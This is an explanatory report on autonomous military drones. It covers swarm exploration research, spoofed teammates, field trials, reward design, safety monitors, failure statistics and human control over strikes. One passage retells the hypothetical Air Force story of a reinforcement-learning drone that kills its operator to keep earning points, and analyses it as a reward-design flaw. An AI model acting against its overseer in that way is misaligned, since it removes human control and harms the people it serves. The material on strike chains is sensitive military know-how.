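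IMAGINE's simulated drones learned to explore by trial and error, in teams of up to four. They sent each other new lidar scans continuously and whole maps whenever they regained contact. The scans accounted for 60 to 85 per cent of the map cells that drones got from each other but used 1 per cent of the bandwidth. Sending new data as it arrives therefore uses far less bandwidth than sending the whole map, although Leite and colleagues did not compress the maps.

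Surprisingly, teams that communicated more explored less. Leite and colleagues suspect that their drones had learned to avoid explored areas. The drones stayed out of a chamber that a teammate had already mapped, even if it was the only way to the remaining rooms. This is probably a weakness of what these drones learned, since a planner that computes routes through known space would send them across the chamber.

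### Local rules with up to 512 robots

*SenseSwarm* (Que, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested simple rules on a much larger scale, in 1,620 simulations with 32 to 512 ground robots on 12 building floors. The robots coordinate through a shared map instead of sending each other messages. Each robot adds what it senses to the map, which also records where robots have been and where they are crowded together. A robot reads only the part of the map around it and moves towards unexplored space and away from crowds. A neural network also predicts the walls and rooms just beyond the explored area, and the robots tend to move towards places where its predictions are uncertain.

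With 256 robots, methods without prediction took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as SenseSwarm to make 80 per cent of the map "known", not counting one method that never got that far. But SenseSwarm's "known" area includes predicted rooms that no robot has seen. Robots that went to the nearest frontier physically covered 95 per cent of a building in 4 to 14 per cent less time than SenseSwarm. Soldiers could use predicted walls to plan a route, but they couldn't learn from a prediction who is inside a room.

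The shared map also updated instantly for every robot and never lost data. Que and colleagues acknowledge that a real swarm would need some way to provide such a map. The robots choose their movements locally, but they depend on the map as much as centrally planned robots depend on the computer that plans for them.

### Avoiding each other

Crowding makes collisions much more common. In Que and colleagues' simulations, robots that went to the nearest frontier touched another robot 0.01 times per 100 metres in a team of 32, and 3.99 times in a team of 512. With SenseSwarm's crowding rule, the rate in the larger team was 0.52. Collisions are more serious for drones than for ground robots, which can survive a bump, because a drone that touches another may fall.

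RACER's drones send each other their planned paths and choose paths that don't conflict. This is less reliable when the messages are old. Suppose two drones fly towards each other, each at 1.5 m/s, and can brake at 3 m/s². Each needs 1.5² / (2 × 3), or 0.375 metres, to stop. If their position messages are 0.2 seconds old, the gap between the drones has shrunk by 0.6 metres since they sent those messages. They have to start braking while the last reported gap is at least 1.35 metres, plus their own width and any error in their positions.

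Outdoors, position error can be much larger. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes small vehicles with GPS errors of up to 5 metres. The team kept them 5 metres apart in the launch area. A drone that couldn't find a clear path had to hover while it looked for one, which drained a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

### When the link drops

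In a mesh network, two drones can communicate through a third that relays their messages. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones with a radio range of 25 metres that halves with every wall, so the range through three walls is about 3 metres. Under these conditions, a team spreading out through a building would soon split into separate groups unless some drones stayed behind in corridors as relays.

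The software also needs a rule for rooms assigned to a drone that has lost contact. In Mahesh and colleagues' simulation, a drone's claim to a frontier expires after 15 seconds. If the drone is still working but out of contact, a teammate may search the same place. In RACER, a drone stays out of blocks assigned to others even after it loses contact with them, which avoids duplicated work. But if the missing drone has crashed, a rule like this can leave its rooms unsearched. Where drones are likely to be lost, claims that expire are probably safer, because a repeat search only wastes battery.

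### When a team member isn't real

Drones that share maps and claims also share errors. Mahesh and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which one compromised drone in a team of eight also poses as several others. The fake teammates claim frontiers and report walls that don't exist. The real drones stay away from those areas and finish early, with no sign that anything has gone wrong. In one simulated office, the team stopped after 233 seconds with 72 per cent explored. With eight fakes, teams without a defence left up to 25 per cent of the space unexplored on average, and 45 per cent in offices.

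The defences use only the drones' own sensors. In the simplest, each drone checks a teammate's reports against what it later sees itself, and stops trusting a teammate whose reports are wrong too often. This defence raised exploration back above 99 per cent in a test against four fakes. But when the fakes sent plausible data, it left 3,000 to 4,800 false cells on each map. Each cell is 20 centimetres wide, so 4,000 of them in a single layer would make 160 square metres of false wall.

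A stricter rule works better. A drone ignores all maps and claims from a teammate until it has seen that teammate at its reported position, or until two teammates it has already seen confirm the sighting. With this rule, the number of false cells fell to 56 to 63, about the same as without an attack. With no attacker, the checks increased the time the team took to explore 90 per cent of a map from 134 seconds to 155.

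Fakes that reported positions right next to real drones could still get past this rule, so Mahesh and colleagues added another rule that links each physical drone to only one identity. In 2,350 simulated missions, drones wrongly rejected an honest teammate only twice. Two compromised drones working together remain a problem, probably because they can confirm each other's fakes. The simulated drones had exact position data and could usually spot a teammate in view, but spotting one would be much harder in smoke.

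### OFFSET's field exercises

DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tested swarms of air and ground robots in mock towns. In the second exercise, the robots identified places of interest and formed a perimeter around a target, according to DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019). DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that two teams used more than 300 vehicles alongside simulated ones in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell.

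Brown and Adams worked on one of the two teams. Their team had planned for 250 vehicles and brought 183, including 139 drones. To inspect a building, the swarm used four drones for the sides and a fifth for the roof. A central program, the dispatcher, gave each task to the nearest suitable vehicles, which then planned their own paths. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task.

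These vehicles coordinated through a central computer. They communicated through a single mobile-phone base station, and buildings and trees could block the signal. The other team's first network design did not scale, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). The team discovered this in the third exercise and then fixed it. The mission was staged, and printed markers stood in for bombs, entrances and people, so the exercises tested coordination far more than recognition.

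### Two tests in 2026

British, American and Australian soldiers spent three weeks testing drone swarms on Salisbury Plain in 2026. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* reports that operators assigned an area and launched up to six drones, up from two in earlier exercises. It also says the software then divided the area among the drones, which coordinated with each other, scanned the area and sent back images.

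According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the three countries took turns flying their swarms rather than flying them together, and their computer servers exchanged what the drones had found. The British Army considers this exchange the main achievement. It plans to add simulated drones next year to reach the numbers a real swarm might have.

Press photographs of swarms can be misleading about how much the software does. At a British demonstration in April 2026, each of the eight drones had its own human pilot. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) quotes the company as saying the pilots were there for safety and would not be needed in a real operation.

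During Shield AI's flight in Oklahoma, the company's V-BAT surveillance aircraft relayed messages between a ground station and several Hornet strike drones made by Destinus, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. A relay flying high up can reach drones that are too far from the ground station or hidden from it by hills. The team loaded the plans before launch and changed them in flight.

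Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* adds that the software timed the Hornets to arrive from several directions at once, and that a Hornet planned a new route when the V-BAT sent it an updated target position. The aircraft did coordinate, although people had assigned their roles beforehand. The evidence comes from the company, which doesn't say how many Hornets flew or whether anything failed, and neither account mentions jamming during the flight.

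### Swarmer in Ukraine

The best evidence from combat concerns software from the company Swarmer. To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces a 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times. The unit usually flies three drones. Other units have flown up to eight, and Swarmer has tested 25. In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian trench for two bombers, which coordinate to choose which one drops its bombs and when. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that this choice depends on their distance from the target, battery charge and remaining bombs.

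These drones share information and divide a task, so they count as a swarm in the narrower sense, but a very small one. Three drones form only three pairs, but the officer said that at one stage they exchanged so much data that they overloaded their network. With the software, a mission takes three people instead of nine. The software also suits a place with heavy jamming, because the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute.

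The accounts differ on how the swarm finds its target. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), the reconnaissance drone identifies it, while in *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator marks it on the drone's video.

Robert Tollast of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told the Journal that these operations fall short of what many would call a full swarm. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), he writes that swarms have still not been used "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine. He thinks most current systems are better described as one operator controlling several vehicles. His view is compatible with the officer's account, because a hundred missions with three drones each are few in a war in which Ukraine alone built over 1.5 million drones in a year.

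## How the pilot software is trained and tested

Developers update pilot software often, so the version soldiers fly may differ from the one that did well in tests or combat. Each new version normally goes through simulation, tests on the drone's own computer and real flights before release.

### From simulation to release

Suppose an engineer changes the route planner so that the drone stays further from glass. The engineer first runs the new version through thousands of virtual buildings, including ones where earlier versions failed. Applied Intuition UK, which leads a consortium developing British swarm software, told Janes that simulation can run thousands of trials faster than real time. Engineers can then fix basic faults before they pay for time on a test range. But a simulator contains only the problems that someone has modelled. If its virtual depth camera always detects glass, the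 new planner will pass whether or not it works.

In the next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the drone's real computer while a simulator supplies artificial sensor readings and receives the motor commands. This can expose problems with timing, memory and heat. Nova 2's disk caused its one-second stalls, so a test on an office computer with a different disk would probably have missed them.

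Some faults appear only when the whole aircraft is running. Shield AI found that Nova 2's USB 3.0 cameras gave off radio noise that could drown out satellite positioning signals. Its engineers added shielding and kept measuring the interference as they changed the design. They also flew the drone nearly every day, in the laboratory and in a range of real conditions.

Before release, the developers freeze one version and record exactly what it contains. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Developers must also record which AI models and important datasets they used to write or test the software. If AI lets them write new versions faster, testing will probably become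 the slower part of the work.

### What engineers write and what software learns

Most pilot software combines hand-written rules with neural networks that have learned from examples or from practice.

| Part | Usual approach |
|---|---|
| Position estimate | Hand-written equations, with settings fitted to flight data |
| Recognition of people and objects | Learned from labelled pictures |
| Choice of where to look next | Mostly hand-written, learned in some research systems |
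| Flight control | Mostly hand-written, learned in the fastest racing drones |
| Safety monitor | Hand-written, so that engineers can check it |

Engineers can work out from a hand-written rule what it will do in a given case. A neural network stores what it has learned in thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell how it will behave just by reading them, so its developers rely much more on trials.

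A drone that relies on learned control can still estimate its position with hand-written equations. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone built this way at Delft University of Technology. One neural network finds the gates in the camera image, and the software combines the result with inertial readings and a model of the drone to estimate its position. A second, very small network turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a drone trained to fly directly from camera images, which removes many of the intermediate steps that engineers could otherwise check.

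### Reinforcement learning

The Delft team trained its control network with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a drone race |
|---|---|---|
| State | The information available for a decision | Position, speed, orientation and the next gate |
| Action | What the drone does next | A command to each motor |
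| Reward | A number that scores the result | Points for passing a gate, a penalty for crashing |
| Policy | The rule that turns a state into an action | The control network |

The aim is to find a policy that earns the highest average total reward:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If a scout drone chooses one action a second and γ is 0.99, a reward that comes a minute later counts for 55 per cent of its value. With γ at 0.9, it counts for 0.2 per cent, so the drone would learn almost nothing about saving battery for the flight back.

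A new policy acts more or less at random. After each batch of simulated flights, the training program adjusts the policy to make it more likely to repeat actions that led to a better total score than expected, and less likely to repeat the others. The program does this until the policy stops improving. Developers normally switch learning off before release, so the drone doesn't change its policy during a mission.

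In imitation learning, the software copies experts, so nobody has to write a reward. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, use both methods to train agents for simulated long-range air combat. The agents learn to cooperate from rewards and learn manoeuvres from a small set of expert demonstrations. A policy trained only by imitation has little basis for choosing an action in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

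### Badly chosen rewards

The size of each reward matters as much as what it is for, and whoever sets the penalty for crashing also decides how readily the drone risks itself. Suppose a scout drone earns 1 point for every cubic metre it maps and loses 50 points if it crashes. One room of 60 m³ is left, and the drone has a probability p of crashing on the way in. Going in earns 60(1 − p) − 50p points on average, so a well-trained policy would go in whenever p is below about 55 per cent. With a penalty of 400 points, it would go in only when p is below about 13 per cent.

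A reward can also favour unwanted behaviour. If the score for newly mapped space comes from the drone's own map, a drone that loses track of its position can earn points twice for the same room. Developers can prevent this by scoring the drone against the simulator's true floor plan.

Racing teams often add rewards for behaviour they expect to help. In Bahnam and colleagues' six competition networks, the weight for crashing was 10, and the weight for keeping the gates in view was between 0.01 and 0.1. *SkyDreamer* criticises such viewing rewards for building in a human assumption about how to fly. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes drones that were rewarded for winning the race but not for flying fast. They learned agile flight and racing tactics by competing with each other. A scout drone might similarly be rewarded for finding everyone in a simulated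 building, but it would learn only the hiding places that the simulator's designers had thought of.

The best-known story about a badly chosen reward describes a test that never took place. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes forbade a strike, which kept the drone from earning points, so the drone killed the operator. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, reports that an Air Force spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation and that this was a "hypothetical thought experiment".

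The story's logic is sound, however. Suppose there are ten missile sites, the drone earns one point for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. If the drone may attack unless someone forbids it, it earns 6 points if the operator is alive and 10 if the operator is dead. If it earns points only for strikes the operator has approved, it earns 6 points if the operator is alive and none if the operator is dead. The drone could learn to attack its operator only if the simulator included the operator as a possible target. The story is a fair warning about badly designed rewards, but it is not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

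### Racing drones and the simulation gap

A policy can learn to exploit mistakes in its simulator. If the virtual motors respond faster than the real ones, the policy learns turns that the real drone can't make. Engineers call this mismatch the simulation-to-reality gap.

Researchers have used drone races to measure progress in autonomous flight for a decade. In 2016, the fastest drone in an early series of autonomous races reached 0.6 metres per second. In 2019, a drone from Delft averaged 6.8 metres per second. In 2022, a drone called Swift, flying at up to about 22 metres per second, became the first to beat champion human pilots, though its developers had used an external motion-capture system to help train it.

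In April 2025, Bahnam and colleagues raced a drone in a hall in Abu Dhabi where the organisers allowed no external tracking. The drone had one camera and an inertial sensor, reached 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds. The official results list no finishing time for the three human pilots in the races they lost, or for the drone in the final, so crashes probably mattered as much as speed.

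The team's main method for closing the gap was domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings from one training flight to the next. For one network, for example, the team varied the motors' nominal response time of 25 milliseconds by 50 per cent in either direction, from 12.5 to 37.5 milliseconds. A policy that copes with the whole range doesn't need the nominal value to be exact. During the fastest real lap, some measured forces and motor speeds differed from their nominal values by more than 30 per cent, and the drone still finished.

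Bahnam and colleagues then compared 100 simulated runs of each network with its real flights. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it didn't model errors in the drone's camera-based position estimate, an important cause of real crashes. About 90 per cent of the simulated runs succeeded. The most reliable network completed 38 of its 43 real flights, or 88 per cent, and most of the failures came from development or hardware problems. Because the simulator left out position errors, the two percentages are similar partly by coincidence.

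Even two drones of the same model can differ. The Delft drone's camera sat in a flexible mount, so its angle often changed after a crash or repair. The team then flew a slow, safe lap and adjusted the camera angles in the software until its predictions of where the gates would appear matched the images. Soldiers may not have a known object, such as a gate, to calibrate against.

More recent work shows that learned control can transfer well from simulation to real flight when the drone has accurate position data. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that went from simulation to real races against other drones and a human, with no further training. But 42 motion-capture cameras tracked the drones up to 400 times a second. *On Your Own* (2025) covers racing without such equipment and lists safety, transfer from simulation and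 reliable position estimates at extreme speed among the open problems.

A race track is also much easier to learn than an unknown building. The Delft drone had a map of the gates before it took off, and nobody had moved them. It came only third when four drones raced together, because it had no way to avoid the others.

### The X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. In 2023, software trained by reinforcement learning flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme.

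*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the aircraft the state of the art but notes that it leaves out real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air combat. Training for the programme could also take years. A follow-on programme, AIR, is meant to include several aircraft and incomplete information. So far, the dogfights show that a learned policy can fly a real fighter safely under supervision, but not that it could find and fight an enemy on its own.

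*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the safety of a flight-test plan in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. The testers would plan and simulate every scenario before the flight. A human pilot would fly the aircraft into and out of the test area, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time. An indoor drone can't carry a safety pilot, and a person outside can't take over if the radio link drops.

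### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance puts a simple monitor between the pilot software and the motors. The monitor lets normal commands through and intervenes when the aircraft is about to leave safe limits. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), engineers design the monitor separately from the main software, so the monitor handles safety while the main software handles the mission. This gives engineers a much smaller piece of software to verify.

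Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a version for the X-62A. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. The pilot or the AI gives a command.
2. The monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, starting from the aircraft's present state.
3. It calculates the smallest safety margin along that simulated path and checks that the path ends in a safe state.
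4. If the margin is large, the original command goes through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the monitor mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre. At the limit, the backup takes over completely.

The mixture can be written as:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

This λ rises from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup has full control. It is unrelated to the λ in the exploration formula.

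Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 2 m/s and must stay at least half a metre from it. Its backup manoeuvre is to brake at 3 m/s², which takes 2² / (2 × 3), or 0.67 metres, so the backup must take over completely when the wall is 1.17 metres away. The monitor starts to intervene 0.3 metres before that point and raises λ evenly from 0 to 1, so λ is 0.56 when the drone is 1.3 metres from the wall. If the pilot software commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards the wall at that moment, the combined command is 0.44 × 1 − 0.56 × 3, and the drone slows down at 1.2 m/s².

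Simpler monitors switch straight from the main software to the backup. Blending the two is less disruptive, which matters when a drone has to work close to obstacles. Any monitor can still be too cautious. If a drone 0.3 metres wide must stay half a metre from every wall, it can't pass through an opening narrower than 1.3 metres, which rules out most ordinary doors. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the trade-off between interrupting too many safe flights with a cautious monitor and missing some dangerous situations with a permissive one.

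On the X-62A, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-forces in 14 test scenarios over five flights, and the monitor enforced the limits every time. Singletary and colleagues also proved mathematically that the method is safe, which is stronger evidence than 14 successful tests, but the proof assumes an accurate model of the aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor with a learned controller in place of the human pilot, though only in simulation.

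The monitor also depends on correct measurements. It can't stop the drone for a glass door that the depth camera has missed, so a separate sensor that can detect glass would help more than a better monitor.

Run-time assurance can keep a drone inside a boundary or a minimum distance away from troops whose positions it has, because software can calculate both from coordinates. It can't verify that a target is the right one, because coordinates don't show whether a man in a doorway is a fighter or a resident. If the recognition software labels a resident as hostile, the drone can attack him without breaking any of these limits.

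### How much a clean test record shows

Even a perfect test record leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If a drone fails with probability p on each flight, and the flights are independent, the probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

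| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The first two rows use the exact formula because 3/n is slightly too high for small n.) After 300 flights without a failure, the tester can say the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, but not that it is close to zero. Failures raise the bound. The Delft network failed in 5 of 43 flights, which gives an observed rate of 12 per cent and an upper bound of about 23 per cent.

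The calculation assumes that the test flights resemble the missions. Three hundred flights through one empty practice house provide very little evidence about how the drone will perform in a smoky apartment block. Repeated flights along the same route may not be independent, because the same lighting and walls can produce the same result each time.

A software update weakens the claim further because, strictly, the 300 flights are evidence only about the version that flew them. If the change is small and separate from the rest of the code, engineers can reasonably carry over some of the evidence and repeat only the relevant tests. That is harder to justify after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. A team that makes 60 test flights a week and releases a new version every week never gets the bound for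 any one version below about 5 per cent.

### Fifty drones with the same software

If each of 50 drones has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, at least one drone fails in about 39 per cent of missions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This is usually manageable because the other drones can take over the work. The chance that ten or more fail on the same mission is less than one in a billion.

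But drones of the same model run the same software, so a single fault can affect them all at once. Suppose a certain kind of smoke makes the position software fail, and the drones meet it in 1 per cent of missions. Each drone still fails 1 per cent of the time, and the average loss is still half a drone per mission, but the commander loses all 50 drones in 1 per cent of missions and none in the rest. Spare drones help only if they use different sensors or software.

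Shared faults also reduce the value of group tests. Six flights of 50 drones are 300 drone flights, but they count as only six trials for a fault that affects all the drones at once. The upper bound on the probability of such a fault is then 39 per cent per group flight.

In May 2025, more than a dozen unmanned boats running Lattice software from Anduril, an American defence company, failed to follow their instructions and automatically shut down, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Stopping was the intended safe response, but Sherwood News reports that the idle boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. A drone that stops and hovers in a doorway can also block soldiers.

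### Reported failures

Two other accidents with US Navy drone boats in the summer of 2025 involved both software and people. Reuters obtained videos of a July test off California in which one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled boat, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water and was rescued.

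A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and software from another supplier. Parts that pass their own tests can still fail when connected to each other. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment on the accidents.

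Anduril's aircraft have also crashed and had mechanical faults. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary from late 2025. An Altius drone released from a plane over Florida fell 8,000 feet to the ground, and a second one spiralled down in another test. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* adds that a Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, crashed during US Army training in Germany in January 2025. In August, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of the company's unmanned fighter before a planned flight, and a crashed interceptor drone started a 22-acre fire. The Daily Upside places the fire in Oregon, and Sherwood News in California.

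These reports don't show how much autonomy contributed to the failures. The engine damage was mechanical, and the accounts of the Altius crashes don't give a cause. Ukrainian soldiers' complaints about the Ghost drone concerned Russian jamming of satellite positioning, which tests the navigation software more directly.

Anduril replied that it tests constantly, that "We do fail… a lot", and that the reported failures were a tiny fraction of its testing. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established companies were trying to "knock us down a peg". The company has a point, since a developer that never crashes a prototype probably isn't testing it hard enough. But it is hard to judge whether a "tiny fraction" is a good record without knowing the number of tests, how difficult they were and which software versions flew.

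### The Pentagon's test office

An independent tester can require those numbers. In the United States, that tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to check whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions.

The government has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), lists $336.1 million for fiscal 2026 and a request for $112.4 million for 2027. Total spending on research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion over the same period, and the office would receive about 3 cents of every $100 in 2027.

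The testing office had already lost most of its staff in a reorganisation in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, breaks down the office's civilian positions by area, with a total of 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare group fell from 19 positions to 5. A letter from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes a higher starting figure of 126 civilian positions and leaves out the partial recovery. The number of weapons programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

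Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They also worried that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. By February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on that route.

Outsiders have less information too. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its public annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) links the removal to the wider dispute over the cuts. A draft Senate bill would add to the office's work by requiring it to check autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a database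 of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing numbers.

### Field early or test first?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the test office slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Former senior officials replied that cuts to the office could speed up delivery but would remove an important independent check.

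There are good reasons to give soldiers new drones early. Simulators miss faults, as the Delft team found, and a test range has no enemy who changes tactics. Delay can also get soldiers killed if they have to enter buildings without a drone that works most of the time. Russian forces in Ukraine changed their minefields within weeks, so a breaching drone that spends years in testing may not suit the minefields in use when it is ready.

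Armies learn from early use only if they keep good records. A drone that disappears inside a building may leave no log, so the army may never find out whether jamming, a wall or a software fault brought it down. Recognition errors are even harder to trace. After a strike, soldiers may never learn who the dead were, so the software's mistake may be recorded as a success. Giving the drone to the whole army at once also spreads any fault to every unit.

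How long testing takes depends on how low a failure rate the army needs to establish. Putting an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate takes 300 flights without a failure, or a month at ten flights a day. A bound of 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 flights, or ten months, by which time both the software and the enemy's tactics may have changed. Outside an emergency, a month is a reasonable delay for most drones, but ten months is harder to justify for an unarmed scout, because a failure usually means losing only the drone.

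Unarmed scout drones are the best candidates for early fielding, in small numbers and with crews who know that a room the map shows as empty may be occupied. Units that fly them should log every flight and its software version, and send the logs to testers outside the company. Software that identifies people for attack should pass independent tests before it is fielded, because any error it makes in combat may kill someone.

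## Who decides on force, and how well people can supervise

Tests can measure how often recognition software is wrong, but someone still has to decide whether to attack what it finds. A person can decide seconds before a strike, or hours earlier by approving an area and a type of target. To stop a mistaken strike, the person needs a working radio link, enough time, and few enough drones to watch.

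### The kill chain step by step

The US military divides a strike into six steps. For each step, the table shows what software can already do, what a person still has to decide, and what changes if the drone loses its communications link.

| Step | Software | Person | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches an area and flags possible targets | Decides where to search and for what | The drone can keep searching, but nobody sees what it flags |
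| Fix | Computes the target's position and classifies it | Checks that it is what the software takes it for | Nobody checks the classification |
| Track | Follows the target as it moves | Watches for bystanders and for signs of surrender | The drone may switch to a similar object without anyone noticing |
| Target | Ranks targets and proposes a drone or weapon for each | Decides whether an attack is lawful and worth the risk | The drone waits or returns, unless someone approved the attack in advance |
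| Engage | Flies to the target and strikes | Releases the weapon, and may be able to call it off | The strike continues or stops, depending on how people set it up |
| Assess | Compares pictures from before and after | Judges what the strike hit and whether to strike again | Nobody learns the result until another drone or a soldier looks |

A person is "in the loop" if the strike needs their approval, "on the loop" if the software can attack on its own but they can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can neither approve nor stop it. Losing the link prevents a strike that needs approval, but if the person only has a veto, the strike goes ahead and they can no longer stop it. A drone can therefore start a mission with someone on the loop and end it with nobody in control if it enters a concrete building that blocks the signal. Designers can make the drone break off whenever it loses contact,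 but then an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link.

Officials don't always use these terms in the same way. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of an article by Katrina Manson, covers Swarm Forge, a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms. A defence official told Manson that people in the contest's trials are on the loop, because drones can find and attack a target autonomously while a human commander confirms the choice. If the attack has to wait for that confirmation, the commander is in the loop in the usual sense. When comparing systems, it therefore helps to know what happens if the person does nothing.

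### What terminal guidance leaves to the operator

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and software flies the last stretch. In August 2026, Manson reported on a demonstration she had watched on a farm in Maryland. Five quadcopters, running software from the company Auterion and carrying chalk instead of explosives, took off from a cornfield and formed a V. The operator marked five spots on the lead drone's picture of a Cold War British tank, one for each drone, then lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another.

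The operator had chosen the target, the number of drones, the spot each would hit and the time of the attack. The software only had to fly the drones there and follow the tank if it moved. Because a person selected the target, this kind of system does not fit the US definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers weapons that both select and engage targets.

Until the operator presses the button, they can change or cancel everything. After that, they can stop the attack only if the software accepts an abort command, the link still works and there is time. If the operator needs three seconds to notice a bystander and react, and the command takes another second to arrive, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 80 metres in the meantime. The operator therefore can't stop the attack in response to anything that happens when the drone is less than 80 metres from its target.

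The operator may not see the bystander. In Maryland, reddish dust covered the side of the tank as soon as the drones began to hit it, and smoke from real explosives would do the same. At Fort Polk, the 101st Airborne's brigade wanted terminal guidance because its drones lost contact behind a tree line. That is a good reason to use it, but without contact the operator could not have called those drones back.

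### Who chose the target in six cases

Most of the evidence about more autonomous drones comes from demonstrations, wreckage or their makers. The Maryland flight is among the better documented because a reporter saw it, but the company staged it on its own ground, against a target that wasn't hiding.

In January 2026, one operator attacked inflatable tanks with armed drones at Camp Blanding in Florida. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), which relies on Auterion's press release, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of weapons. Three drones then flew to separate targets and struck them, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance. The operator was in the loop, but made one decision that covered all three strikes.

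The Pentagon confirms the main facts but not the role of AI. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) quotes a defence official who said that one operator commanded three types of drone and struck targets almost simultaneously. When asked, the official did not specify whether or how the drones used AI. DefenseScoop counts four drones, one of which led the other three. It dates the event to 8 January, while Auterion gives 13 January, a date repeated in Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (2026). There may have been two events, or one of the dates may be wrong. The strikes are well attested because the Pentagon released video of tanks exploding, but the video can't show how much the software decided.

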